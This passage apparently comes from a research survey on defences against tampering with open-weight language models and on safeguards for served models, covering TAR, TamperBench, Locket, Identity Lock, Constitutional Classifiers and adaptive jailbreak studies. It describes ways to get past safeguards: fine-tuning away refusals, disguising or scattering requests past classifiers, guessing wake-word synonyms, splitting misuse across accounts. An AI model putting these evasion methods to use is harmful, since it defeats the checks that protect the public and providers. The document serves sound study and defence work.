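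Filtering did best in this table, but its advantage is hard to measure. Rosati and colleagues note that even the unfiltered model from the same project learns effectively only at learning rates of 10⁻⁵ or above, so they give no result for a lower rate. That unfiltered model would be a better baseline than Llama. The 126 steps at the highest rate are also far fewer than the 10,000 in O'Brien and colleagues' own test, which used a single learning rate and different training text. The filter may still have removed the knowledge, but how long the model resisted depended heavily on the attack.

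### The worst of many attempts

Hossain and colleagues automated the search for a strong attack. Their benchmark, TamperBench, covers 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights, including five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct to which other researchers had added defences. The full search runs 40 trials of each of nine kinds of attack on every model, or 7,560 trials in total. A separate program grades each answer to a harmful request from 0 to 1, according to whether it complies and how specific and convincing it is. For each model and attack, the benchmark keeps the most harmful result from the trials that reduced the model's general ability by no more than 10%.

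Every model's worst-case harmfulness exceeded 0.74. The undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 0.88, and TAR, the most resistant of its five defended versions, reached 0.76. The most effective attack on most models combined harmful training examples with jailbreak-style prompts and averaged 0.84. Plain fine-tuning of all the weights averaged 0.82, so an attacker who searches for good settings gains little from a more complex method.

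Larger models did no better. In a smaller search, ordinary harmful fine-tuning brought Qwen3-32B to 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct to 0.93.

Hossain and colleagues initially trained seven defences with the settings from the original papers, and most made little difference. This test may have been unfair to the defences, because only the attacker could adjust its settings. The researchers then searched for better settings for two defences: Booster, which tries to reduce the effect of harmful training steps, and a second implementation of TAR. Against the full-strength attack, harmfulness still reached at least 0.82 in every case.

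Tuning did help against a weakened attack with at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful data. Booster lowered harmfulness after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. The second version of TAR lowered it from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In five of six cases, the tuned defence damaged the model's general ability less than the default one did.

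This weakened attack resembles a customer fine-tuning a model on mostly harmless data with a few bad examples in it. Some defences may therefore prevent accidents even though they don't stop determined attackers. Another defence, CRL, fits this pattern. After fine-tuning on harmless data, average harmfulness was 0.26 with CRL and 0.35 without it, but after malicious attacks it was 0.85 in both cases.

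TamperBench is limited evidence that all barriers fail. It tests only whether models refuse harmful requests, a use in which TAR was weaker even in its inventors' own experiments. It does not test data filtering, and it provides little evidence on whether TAR's separate safeguard for hazardous knowledge works.

### Resistance that costs general ability

TAR had a small advantage in TamperBench, but even before any attack, the TAR model scored only about 0.18 on the benchmark's general knowledge and reasoning test, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model. Hossain and colleagues attribute 0.08 of the loss to answers in the wrong format and the rest to wrong answers. Their harmfulness score is higher for specific and convincing answers, so the TAR model may have scored lower partly because it is worse at answering anything.

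The low score also makes the benchmark's 10% rule hard to apply. For the TAR model, the rule allows a further drop of 0.018. The test has 560 questions, so a score of 0.18 has a sampling error of about 0.016, nearly as large as the allowed drop. The rule also compares the attacked model with the defended one, which had already lost more than half of the original model's score.

TAR's developers had reported a much smaller loss, of about 11 points on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Qi and colleagues found a similar loss on that test but far larger losses on other tests. The table shows results for the later, corrected version of TAR's biology safeguard.

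| Test | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | With TAR |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, multiple choice | 65.7% | 55.0% |
| School mathematics problems | 74.4% | 4.8% |
| Difficult reasoning tasks | 56.1% | 24.9% |
| Programming | 54.7% | 21.1% |
| Harmful requests answered, first test | 22.2% | 32.2% |
| Harmful requests answered, second test | 4.3% | 18.8% |

A multiple-choice test needs only a single letter, but the mathematics, reasoning and programming tests need coherent text, and the TAR model often produced nonsense. It also gave garbled answers to simple biology questions, such as what microbiology is. The last two rows show that the safeguard against hazardous knowledge had weakened the model's ordinary refusals. A developer who checked only general knowledge would have missed nearly all of these problems.

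In TamperBench, two other defences, CTRL and T-Vaccine, did worse than TAR. They reduced the Llama models' general scores from 0.38–0.46 to 0.07–0.09, and average harmfulness after malicious attacks was still at least 0.70.

Attackers face the same trade-off between getting harmful answers and preserving the model's general ability. When Hossain and colleagues dropped the 10% rule and looked only for the most harmful answers, one attack cut Qwen3-8B's general score from 59% to 18%. Testers who ignore general ability can therefore overrate attacks as well as defences.

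### Training against one kind of attack

Defences that simulate attacks have usually covered only a narrow range. All of TAR's simulated attacks used the AdamW optimiser, changed all the weights and ran for 64 steps. They used only two learning rates for the hazardous-knowledge safeguards and three for refusals. Tamirisa and colleagues later tested other optimisers and report that TAR resisted most of their attacks, so the choice of optimiser alone doesn't explain its failures. Lightweight fine-tuning, which they had not simulated, was a clearer weakness.

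SOPHON, the equivalent method for images, performed well in its inventors' main test, which used one optimiser, but did far worse in longer attacks with other optimisers. Rosati and colleagues also tried optimisers that take the curvature of the loss into account. These undid earlier defences for language models very easily, and Rosati and colleagues recommend including such optimisers in future tests.

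Fine-tuning is only one kind of attack. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that testing against it alone gives an incomplete picture, because people who run a model on their own machines can manipulate its prompts or internal activations with far fewer resources. Kuo and colleagues' work supports this, since they succeeded against SEAM and TAR without any retraining.

### A test that could convince both sides

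No test can try every attack, so a sceptic can always say that the testers missed one. Inventors can also fairly complain if testers use a faulty copy of their defence or attack it with resources it was never meant to withstand. Qi and colleagues suggest a useful comparison with how safes are certified. One American rating means that a safe withstands an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A buyer therefore knows how much protection to expect, even though someone might still be able to open the safe.

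A similar test for models could combine the best features of the existing ones:

1. Before the test, the inventors state which attackers the defence should withstand, including their access, data and computing budget. They also state what result would count as failure, and release the protected weights, the code and a matching model without the defence.
2. People who did not design the defence choose the attacks, with full knowledge of how it works. They can use any optimiser, learning rate or type of fine-tuning within the stated budget, rewrite the weights before training, and alter prompts or activations if the claim covers such attacks. The inventors can check the attack code for errors but can't veto an attack.
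3. The testers run the same search on the matching model. If an attack can't restore the ability even there, its failure on the protected model is not evidence for the defence. For data filtering, the matching model is one that learned from the unfiltered text.
4. They repeat promising attacks with different random orders of the data, choose the best attack on one set of questions and report its score on another.
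5. They measure general ability before and after each attack, using tests that require written answers as well as multiple choice, and compare it with the original model.
6. They publish the best result at each level of computing, for the protected model and the baselines, along with the attacks that failed.

The fourth step uses separate questions because an extensive search would otherwise make even a perfect defence look slightly broken. A model that only guesses will score about 25% on WMDP's 1,273 biology questions, but the best of 40 independent attempts will score about 27.6% by chance. On a test with only 157 questions, the best of 40 would score about 32%.

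Plotting the attacker's best result against the compute used would show how much work the defence adds and at what point it stops helping. This would be more informative than counting the training steps a defence withstands. Step counts are hard to compare across papers because a step can involve a few examples or hundreds, and can change the weights a little or a lot. Developers could claim success if, up to a stated compute limit, the protected model stayed close to a model that never had the restricted ability, without losing much general ability. Sceptics could accept that claim without agreeing that the defence is unbreakable. The test would have to be repeated when a better attack appeared.

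Such a test would be practical for small models and short attacks, as TamperBench demonstrates. It would be harder to run on the defences that are claimed to last longest. One of O'Brien and colleagues' attacks on a filtered model took about 17 hours on two graphics cards, so 40 trials of that attack would take about 28 days on the same cards.

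## Restrictions on models behind a service, compared with jailbreak defences

Most of the attacks that defeated TAR, RepNoise and the image barriers began with a copy of the weights. A provider that keeps the weights on its own machines rules those attacks out, because its customers have only black-box access, through prompts or sometimes a fine-tuning service. This shrinks the set of possible attacks in the robustness measure R. The attacker's budget also shrinks, because the provider can log every attempt, close the account behind it and change the defence before the next one.

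Supporters of this approach don't expect it to stop every attack. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published three days after it released Claude Fable 5, Anthropic says it doubts that any provider can currently prevent all jailbreaks. It wants jailbreaks that are easy to find to unlock only a few narrow answers, and universal jailbreaks, which work on a wide range of forbidden requests, to be very hard to find. It also monitors traffic so that it can shut down attacks that succeed.

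A service can restrict abilities that a customer hasn't paid for, or that no ordinary customer should have. Research on restricting paid features, called "feature locking", has mostly developed separately from research on jailbreaks. The technical problem is nearly the same, since in both cases the user is trying to get at an ability the model has through prompts. But jailbreak defences have undergone much harder tests.

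### One refusal adapter for each feature

Locket, He and colleagues' pay-per-feature lock for chatbots, doesn't need a password because the chatbot company already knows who has logged in. A program looks up what that customer has bought and makes the model refuse everything else.

The refusals come from adapters, which are small sets of weights that the company adds to the model's own. Locket works as follows:

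1. For each feature, the company collects typical requests and pairs each one with a correct answer and a fixed refusal.
2. For each request, the training program searches for the worst-case change to the model's internal activations. This is the change, up to a set size, that does most to make the model answer instead of refusing.
3. The program then trains the feature's adapter to produce the refusal even with that change in place. It also keeps the model's replies to general conversation close to the original ones.
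4. When a customer logs in, the company adds up the adapters for all the features that customer hasn't bought, caps the strength of the sum and attaches it to the model.

If x is the request, c the refusal, r the correct answer and δ the change to the activations, the loss for a single request is

L = −log π(c | x, δ) − log(1 − π(r | x, δ))

where π is the probability the model gives to a reply. The first part falls as the refusal becomes more likely, and the second as the correct answer becomes less likely. To find δ, the program minimises the same expression with c and r swapped. The idea is that any jailbreak has to work by changing the activations, so training against the worst change of a given size should also cover prompts that nobody has written yet.

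The cap in step 4 solves a problem that appeared when He and colleagues combined adapters. Each adapter strengthens a general tendency to refuse, and several together made the model answer every prompt with a string of apologies. Locket measures an adapter's strength in each layer by its largest singular value and sets

cap = τ × strength of the strongest single adapter

Suppose the adapters for mathematics and coding have strengths of 3 and 2 in the same direction, and τ is 0.8. Their sum has a strength of 5 and the cap is 2.4, so Locket multiplies the sum by 0.48. If the two adapters acted in unrelated directions, the sum would have a strength of 3, and Locket would multiply it by 0.8. Locket therefore reduces the sum most when the adapters reinforce each other.

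He and colleagues tested three models with seven or eight billion weights, using mathematics, database queries, summarising and general knowledge as the features to lock. The models refused every request for a locked feature, whichever combination was locked. Four automated jailbreak methods succeeded at most 5% of the time, compared with 12% to 97% against a lock based on the password-locked models of Greenblatt and colleagues. Attaching the adapters takes about a second at login and doesn't slow the replies.

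The paper reports a loss of no more than 7% on unlocked features, but this figure is in percentage points. In the worst case, Llama's accuracy in mathematics fell from 28% to 21% when the researchers locked database queries and general knowledge, so a customer who had paid for mathematics would lose a quarter of the correct answers. The researchers attribute the drop to overlap between features, since their general knowledge test includes mathematical questions.

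The robustness figure has larger gaps. The researchers attacked only models with a single locked feature, although a customer who has bought few features would have several adapters attached and scaled down together. In the example above, each adapter would work at less than half its trained strength, which might make the adapters easier to get past. The researchers also counted an attack as successful if the reply contained no words such as "sorry" or "unable", so nonsense counts as a success and a correct solution that begins with an apology counts as a failure. Finally, they assume the attacker has no access to the weights. Locket leaves the original model unchanged, so anyone with the weights could run it without the adapters.

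### Secret wake words

*Identity Lock* (Su, Gao and colleagues, 2025) considers a company that has fine-tuned a model through another firm's service and then leaks its API key, the credential that lets a program use the model. Anyone with the key can send requests straight to the provider and bypass the checks in the company's own software, so the restriction has to be built into the model.

Su and colleagues train the model to answer only when a request begins with a secret phrase containing the model's name. In their training data, 90% of the questions start with the phrase and are paired with the correct answer. The other 10% lack the phrase and are paired with "Sorry, I don't know." The company only needs to upload this data, so the method works on commercial models. Without the phrase, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini still answered 1% of multiple-choice questions and 19% of questions in medical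 conversations.

The lock also accepts phrases that are only close to the correct one. When Su and colleagues used the ordinary word "vivid" as the wake word, each of the three synonyms they tried unlocked the model at least 99.8% of the time, and an unrelated word worked on up to 33% of questions. When the wake word was an invented name, unrelated words never worked, but one of three similar names unlocked the model almost every time. The training had evidently tied the lock to the meaning of the phrase, whereas an ordinary password check compares characters and would have rejected every synonym.

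Su and colleagues recommend invented names, and note that trying a whole dictionary would trigger many refusals and be easy to notice. Three guesses would attract much less attention. A disgruntled employee, one of the attackers they consider, may also know the phrase and pass it on with the key. Locket has no secret phrase to leak, but customers could still share a login, which the provider would have to detect in other ways.

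### Refusals, filters and routing

Refusal training is the basic jailbreak defence, and it leaves the underlying ability in the weights. Locket is a removable form of refusal training, so it probably has the same weaknesses as permanent refusal training.

Providers with more at stake add classifiers, separate AI systems that check requests and replies. He et al. reject this for feature locking because they think a provider would have to train a filter for every combination of features, or 255 filters for eight features. This seems mistaken, because a provider could train one filter per feature and run only those for the features a customer lacks, as Locket does with its adapters.

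Anthropic already does something similar. Its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes one underlying model sold under two names. In Fable 5, the version for the general public, classifiers screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model by collecting its answers. Flagged requests go to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, and the user sees a notice. Mythos 5 lacks some of these safeguards and is for selected organisations that defend computer systems. Anthropic also planned to give some biomedical researchers a version with the cybersecurity safeguards but without the biology and chemistry ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, describes the same division.

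Routing makes false alarms less harmful. An honest user whose request sets off a classifier gets a good answer instead of a refusal, so the provider can set the classifiers to trigger in doubtful cases. Anthropic did this deliberately, and reported that fewer than 5% of sessions were affected. It calls the probably harmless requests that it still blocks a "safety margin". An attacker who gets slightly past the classifiers should reach only material in that margin.

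An attacker whose request is rerouted still gets an answer from Opus 4.8, so that model needs good safeguards of its own. Routing also makes the service harder to assess. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, several independent organisations couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 because the service refused some of their test questions or passed them to the weaker model.

### Constitutional Classifiers

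The best-documented filters are Anthropic's. The company writes a "constitution", a description of what a model may and may not discuss, and uses AI to generate training examples from it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the original design, in which one classifier checks the user's input and another checks the model's output as it appears. This system added 23% to the cost of running the model and refused 0.38% of real traffic.

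In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found two general ways around this design. Attackers could get a harmful request past the input classifier by scattering it through harmless material for the model to piece together. They could also have the model disguise its answer to look innocent to a classifier that hadn't seen the question. These tricks made the model less useful. On a test of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74% normally but 32% and 49% under two attacks of this kind. The gap between the two attacks worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers can find disguises that impair the model less.

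They rebuilt the system in three stages:

- An "exchange classifier" checks the output together with the input, so a disguised answer appears next to the request that explains it.
- To save money, a cheap classifier checks all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a better one. The cheap classifier can raise many false alarms because its alarms lead to a second check instead of a refusal.
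- The final version replaces the cheap classifier with a probe that uses the activations the model has already computed.

The probe is a single weighted sum of the activations a at each token:

probability of harm = σ(w · a + b)

Training determines w and b, and σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. The system averages the scores over neighbouring tokens, so one odd word can't block a reply. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that such a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token for an open model with 27 billion weights, compared with about eight billion for a separate classifier with four billion weights. When the probe raises an alarm, the second classifier also scores the exchange, and the decision uses a weighted average of the two scores. In a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe passed 5.5% of exchanges to the second classifier, and the complete system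 flagged 0.05%.

Anthropic paid outside testers to try to make each version answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A jailbreak counted as high-risk if it got answers to more than five of the questions, each at least half as detailed as the answer from a model without safeguards. The cost column compares each version's extra computing with that of the older two-classifier design.

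| System | Cost | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Jailbreaks per thousand attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

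The saving in cost is clear, but the gain in robustness is less certain because the final system's figure depends on one jailbreak. If that system were no better than the oldest one, testers would have found an average of about 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks in 198,000 attempts, and one or none about 12% of the time. The rounds also used different protected models, and sometimes different questions and rewards. The final system's refusal rate of 0.05% is far below the original paper's 0.38%, but slightly above the rates of the two intermediate systems.

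In about 1,736 hours of testing, participants found no jailbreak that got the final system to answer all eight questions. They found none for the system with two classifiers in sequence either. However, Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the paid programme found universal jailbreaks for that system, using automated tools and a lot of effort. When such a programme finds no universal jailbreak, the reason may therefore be only that its participants weren't the most skilled attackers.

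### Defences against attackers who adapt

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. A prompt injection is text planted in a document or web page that hijacks someone else's AI assistant. The original papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded against most of these defences. Nasr and colleagues chose an attack to suit each defence, ran it with plenty of computing power and used the results to improve its inputs. They also ran a contest with more than 500 participants.

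Most defences failed more than 90% of the time:

- Two defences that add protective instructions to the prompt had let through as few as 1% of a fixed set of attacks. The adaptive attack succeeded more than 95% of the time.
- Circuit breaking failed against every harmful request in the test.
- Three of four filters failed more than 90% of the time, and the fourth failed 71% of the time.
- A defence that relies on a hidden test the attacker doesn't know about failed 76% of the time, and 95% once the attacker knew how it worked.

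Human attackers did even better than the automated ones. On a selected set of cases, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the contest participants, taken together, succeeded in all of them.

These numbers don't predict how well Anthropic's classifiers would perform. Three of the four filters were small models, and Nasr and colleagues tested all four against prompt injection. The automated attacker could also see each filter's confidence score and make as many attempts as its computing budget allowed, without risking a ban. A commercial service can hide the score and close accounts, which gives an attacker less information and less time.

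The study weakens the evidence for Locket. Nasr and colleagues think it isn't enough to run general-purpose attack programs with a modest budget and no adaptation to the defence, and they name two of the four programs that He and colleagues used to test Locket. He and colleagues did let the attacks optimise prompts against a copy of the locked model, but they didn't design an attack around Locket's adapters or the way it merges them. In Locket's favour, Nasr and colleagues report that adversarial training has given meaningful robustness only when it searches for new worst cases during training, as Locket does. Even then, it protects only against the kinds of change included in the search.

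Fable 5 shows the same difference between fixed and adaptive attacks. One of Anthropic's outside partners sent it single harmful requests about cyberattacks, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and it complied with none. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) used 7,826 harmful goals and hundreds of thousands of attempts, with three AI judges voting on every apparent success. Both models resisted most attacks, including nearly all that relied on simple disguises. Most of the successful attacks adapted to the model's replies over several attempts.

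### How much effort a universal jailbreak takes

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before and after release, has published the longest series of measurements. According to UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable, report finds* (2025), the time the institute's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose about 40-fold, from minutes to several hours. They still got past the safeguards of every system they tested.

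Results varied widely around the averages. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the institute's results, Davies said jailbreaks took about five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. Open-weight models were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. More capable models weren't much harder to jailbreak, as capability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance. Davies concludes that the improvement came from engineering work on safeguards rather than from more capable models.

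In May 2026, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that the same team had needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot. In February, the institute, UK AISI, had announced an automated method that finds universal jailbreaks for the best-defended systems. The time skilled people need to break a system may therefore become a poor measure of how hard it is to break.

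Anthropic reported that participants in a public reward programme had found no universal jailbreak of Fable 5 in more than 1,000 hours. This can't be compared directly with six hours of work by a specialist team. The British institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 in a short first test, which again suggests that experts achieve more per hour than participants in open programmes.

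*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), by the research organisation FAR.AI, measures how much money an attacker would have to spend to make a model reliably help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions. Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each failed for less than $300. All four are commercial models from large companies, so the results show that a provider that keeps its model behind a service also has to build strong safeguards into that service.

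### Repairing a defence after release

Fable 5 is also a detailed example of a repair. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that researchers at Amazon found a way to make the model identify flaws in software and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June 2026, three days after the model's release, the US government responded with export controls that barred foreign nationals from using it. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone.

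Over the next two weeks, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and the model returned the next day. As with OpenAI's withdrawal of the GPT-4o update, this was possible only because the company had kept the weights to itself.

The repair also had drawbacks. Customers lost the model for almost three weeks, and the new classifier flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The 99% figure applies to one technique and is little guide to the next. Anthropic also argues that the original finding was minor, because every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. It objected to the recall of a widely used product over a narrow jailbreak.

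People can disagree about whether something counts as a jailbreak. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* covers another claim from the days after the launch, which Anthropic rejected. Anthropic and several other firms have since begun drafting a common scale that would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to what other tools can do, how many kinds of task it unlocks, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easy it is to find. The first criterion resembles a comparison with the baseline of what an attacker could do without the protected model.

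A provider can also leave known jailbreaks unfixed. In *Security Stress Test* (2026), FAR.AI got past the built-in safeguards of DeepSeek-V4-Pro 98% to 100% of the time. A publicly known jailbreak for the previous model still worked unchanged.

### What filters can miss

A filter that checks one request at a time can't detect misuse that only appears across many. Suppose someone splits a harmful project into 50 questions, each of which a student might ask. If the filter scores each question and blocks those above a threshold, any threshold low enough to block these questions would also block the same questions from students. A fine-tuning service that checks training examples individually has the same problem.

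The provider can respond by reviewing a customer's requests together. Anthropic keeps all traffic to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days, partly to find attacks that span many requests. This reduces customers' privacy, and some outside evaluators withheld their confidential test questions because of it. Reviewing requests together fails if the attacker spreads the questions over unconnected accounts or several companies' models, because no provider can then review them as a set.

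Cryptography also limits what filters can catch. With good encryption, telling an encrypted harmful message from an encrypted harmless one without the key takes an impractical amount of computing. A filter that can't decode the messages therefore has no basis for treating them differently, even if the model it protects can decode them. Formal results extend this to messages that anyone could decode with enough computing, as long as decoding takes more work than the filter can do and less than the model can. They show that no filter much weaker than the model can catch every harmful request while letting all harmless ones through.

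These results are about what is possible in principle and assume a model that can decode such messages reliably. The filter could also block everything it can't interpret, but this would cause more false alarms. For now, disguising a request seems to make the model's answers considerably worse, as the fall in Opus 4's science score suggests, but that protection should weaken as models get better at handling disguises. Anthropic's probe may avoid part of the problem because it works on the model's own activations. If the model has decoded a request in order to answer it, those activations should contain some trace of the meaning, though nobody has proved that a probe will always find it.

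### Served models and released weights compared

All the advantages of a service depend on the weights staying private. If someone steals the weights of a model like Fable 5, the classifiers and routing stay on the provider's servers, and the thief only has to undo the refusal training. A model protected by Locket takes even less work, because the copy stored on disk is already unlocked. Secure hardware could make theft harder, but once a stolen copy runs elsewhere, the provider is in the position described in the table's last row.

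| Restriction | Access the attacker needs | Typical failure | Can the defender repair it afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature lock tied to an account (Locket) | An account that can send prompts | A jailbreak prompt gets past the refusal, or locking one feature damages another | Yes, by retraining one adapter |
| Feature lock with a secret phrase (Identity Lock) | A leaked API key and a guess at the phrase | A synonym works, or an insider shares the phrase | Yes, by fine-tuning again with a new phrase and telling every authorised user |
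| Refusal training on a served model | An account that can send prompts | Adaptive prompts get an answer | Yes, by retraining the model or adding a filter |
| Classifiers and routing on a served model | An account, and usually many attempts | Disguised requests, or misuse spread over many requests | Yes, by adding a classifier, often with more false alarms |
| Barrier in released weights | A downloaded copy, or for some attacks only the ability to change inputs | Fine-tuning restores the ability, or altered inputs avoid the barrier | Only in later releases; existing copies stay as they are |

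## Whether a higher cost for the attacker is enough

A barrier in released weights may still slow attackers down or raise their costs even if they can get past it, and researchers disagree about how valuable that is.

Supporters count any delay or expense for the attacker as a gain. Henderson and colleagues want adapting a model for harmful uses to take more data, computing power and talent, and they see this as one layer of protection alongside licences and access controls. On this view, a barrier doesn't have to stop everyone, because many attackers have little money, skill or patience.

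Critics say that a barrier that a capable person can remove misleads the people who rely on it, including the developer deciding whether to publish the weights. Casper and colleagues worry that without shared tampering tests, developers have an incentive to add superficial safeguards that look good in evaluations. Rosati and colleagues, who designed a barrier, write that even a high training cost deters only attackers with few skills or resources, and wouldn't stop a state developing weapons.

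### What an attack costs

The main costs of an attack by fine-tuning are

cost = attempts × steps × price per step + data + skilled work

The attack by O'Brien and colleagues on a filtered model took about 10,000 steps and 17 hours on two graphics cards. If each card rents for $3 an hour, the attack costs about $100, or one cent per step. Casper and colleagues similarly suggest that thousands of steps may cost only tens of dollars.

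The table applies this price to TAR, using step counts from Rosati and colleagues at the attacker's best learning rate in each case. The prices are rough because the cost of a step depends on the model and how much text the step processes.

| | Unprotected Llama | Llama with TAR |
|---|---|---|
| Steps to pass 60% on hazardous biology questions | 10 | about 66 |
| Computing for one run | $0.10 | $0.66 |
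| Computing for 40 runs with different settings | $4 | $26 |
| Skill | Ordinary fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning with a well-chosen learning rate |

TAR multiplied the number of steps by 6.6, but the TAR model also started from a lower score and had to gain 31 points, compared with 12 for the unprotected model. It needed about 2.1 steps per point, only 2.5 times as many as the unprotected model's 0.8. The total number of steps is the better measure of delay, because the low starting score is part of the protection. Steps per point is a better measure of how well the model resists training, although models don't gain points at a steady rate. A model treated with RMU started from a score similar to the TAR model's and needed about 23 steps, so TAR required roughly three times as many.

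The score of 10 is also uncertain, because Rosati and colleagues seem to have checked the models only every ten steps, so the unprotected model may have passed 60% sooner. Whichever ratio is right, TAR adds less than a dollar of computing to a single run, because the unprotected attack is so cheap.

Data could be a larger obstacle, depending on what the attacker wants. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) removed refusals with 51 harmful requests and answers. The relearning tests by Shilov and colleagues showed that restoring missing knowledge takes far more text. Casper and colleagues think it is unclear whether having to find the data would hold attackers back. OpenAI's researchers assembled hazardous biology data to test their own model, and thought a novice would lack the expertise to build some of it.

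The need for skill can disappear quickly once someone automates the work. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) tracks "uncensored" models, whose refusals someone has deliberately removed, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Until November 2025, making one required some knowledge of how language models work internally. Then a free tool made it possible with a single command. New uncensored models rose from about 89 a month to 338, and the number of people or groups making them rose from about 640 to more than 1,055. The tool accounts for only part of the increase, since it produced a little over half of the new models. It removes ordinary refusals, so its success is weak evidence about barriers designed to resist tampering. But someone could also automate the removal of a barrier that only experts can remove today.

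### What else the attacker could use

A barrier can't raise an attacker's costs above the price of the next best option:

added cost = min(cost of breaking the barrier, cost of the cheapest alternative) − cost without the barrier

Suppose an attack costs $1 without a barrier and $10,000 with one, but another open model would serve the attacker equally well for $200. The barrier then raises the attacker's cost by $199, and making it ten times stronger would not raise that cost further.

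For many attackers, the easiest alternative is to lie to an ordinary model. *Guardrails Under Test* describes a pilot study in which Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works against terrorist use of the internet, graded nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models. Models complied with 17% of requests that stated an explicit intent to do harm and 42% of those that gave research as their purpose. Each request was a single question without any jailbreak. About a third of all answers gave real help beyond what a web search would return.

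Attackers can also switch to another open model. For example, an attacker who wants help with hacking can download a rival to Kimi K3.1 Pro that scored higher than its released version. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the best open models only several months behind the best closed ones. A barrier in one leading open model may therefore delay attackers only until another developer releases an equally capable model without one. The delay would be longer if all leading developers of open models used barriers, but they have no agreement to do so.

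An attacker can distill a stronger model only if it answers their queries, and the company that runs it can watch for large-scale copying and close the accounts involved.

Training a language model from scratch is usually too expensive to be a realistic option for an attacker. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on 550 billion tokens, about 1,800 times as many as the 305 million used in the attack on those models. Training a small image classifier from scratch is realistic, as the new network in the SOPHON experiment showed.

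### Sharing the altered weights

The calculation so far counts the full cost for every attacker, but with open weights, one person can pay it and publish the altered model. If removing a barrier costs $10,000 and 1,000 people download the altered model, the cost averages $10 per download, and most of those people need no skill beyond running a model. The barrier then has to deter the most capable person who is willing to share the altered model.

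People already share large numbers of uncensored models, meaning models without refusals. Between January 2024 and March 2026, 10a Labs found 3,471 original uncensored models on Hugging Face and another 8,164 copies compressed to run on ordinary computers. Three accounts made 52% of the copies. One of those accounts, which had 936 copies, has since disappeared from the site, but further copies remain elsewhere. The counts are approximate because an AI system classified the models and nobody checked its accuracy by hand. An earlier study of cybercrime, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), found 11,598 uncensored models with an average of 15,461 downloads each. The download figures don't show how many separate people used the models or how many of them were criminals.

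Sharing an altered model doesn't always remove the barrier for everyone, however, because some are too large for most people to run. About 41% of the repositories that 10a Labs found hold models with three to eight billion weights, which fit on a good home computer, whereas Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion. *Guardrails Under Test* calls this a logistics barrier that disappears as soon as someone runs a copy stripped of its restrictions as a service. 10a Labs describes a company that already sells access to uncensored models, though they are far smaller than Kimi K3.1 Pro.

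The attacker may also have reasons to keep the altered weights private. Many people want a chatbot that never refuses, so whoever makes one gains an audience. Far fewer want a model with restored knowledge of biological weapons, and publishing one would attract police attention. A state that made one would probably keep it secret. The figures from 10a Labs cover the removal of refusals, so they are weak evidence that anyone would publish a filtered model after teaching it the missing biology.

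Sharing also matters less for commercial image classifiers. A customer who unlocks a bird classifier for night-camera pictures can help only people who want to classify the same birds at night. Publishing the weights would also show the owner that someone had broken the licence. Customers of a fine-tuning service never receive the altered weights, so they can't publish them.

### What authorised users pay

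An attacker has to remove a barrier only once, but honest users experience its side effects whenever they use the model. For three barriers in language models, the table compares what an attacker needs to remove each one with its side effects for honest users.

| Barrier | Extra work for the attacker | Cost to authorised users |
|---|---|---|
| TAR | About 66 steps instead of 10 | 11 points of general knowledge, and nearly all ability at school mathematics |
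| SpecDef | A model about 4 to 10 times larger during training, if the barrier covers every layer | No fine-tuning for any purpose, unless they remove the barrier too |
| Filtering out hazardous biology | From about 100 extra steps to more than 10,000, depending on the attack | Specialist biology, with no measured loss outside biology |

TAR is a poor tradeoff on these figures. It makes the model less capable for everyone, including the attacker, but a developer could achieve that by releasing a smaller model, which would also be cheaper to run. An honest company that wants to adapt a SpecDef model has to do the same work as an attacker, and may give up sooner. Filtering mainly affects people who need the missing subject for legitimate work, such as vaccine researchers.

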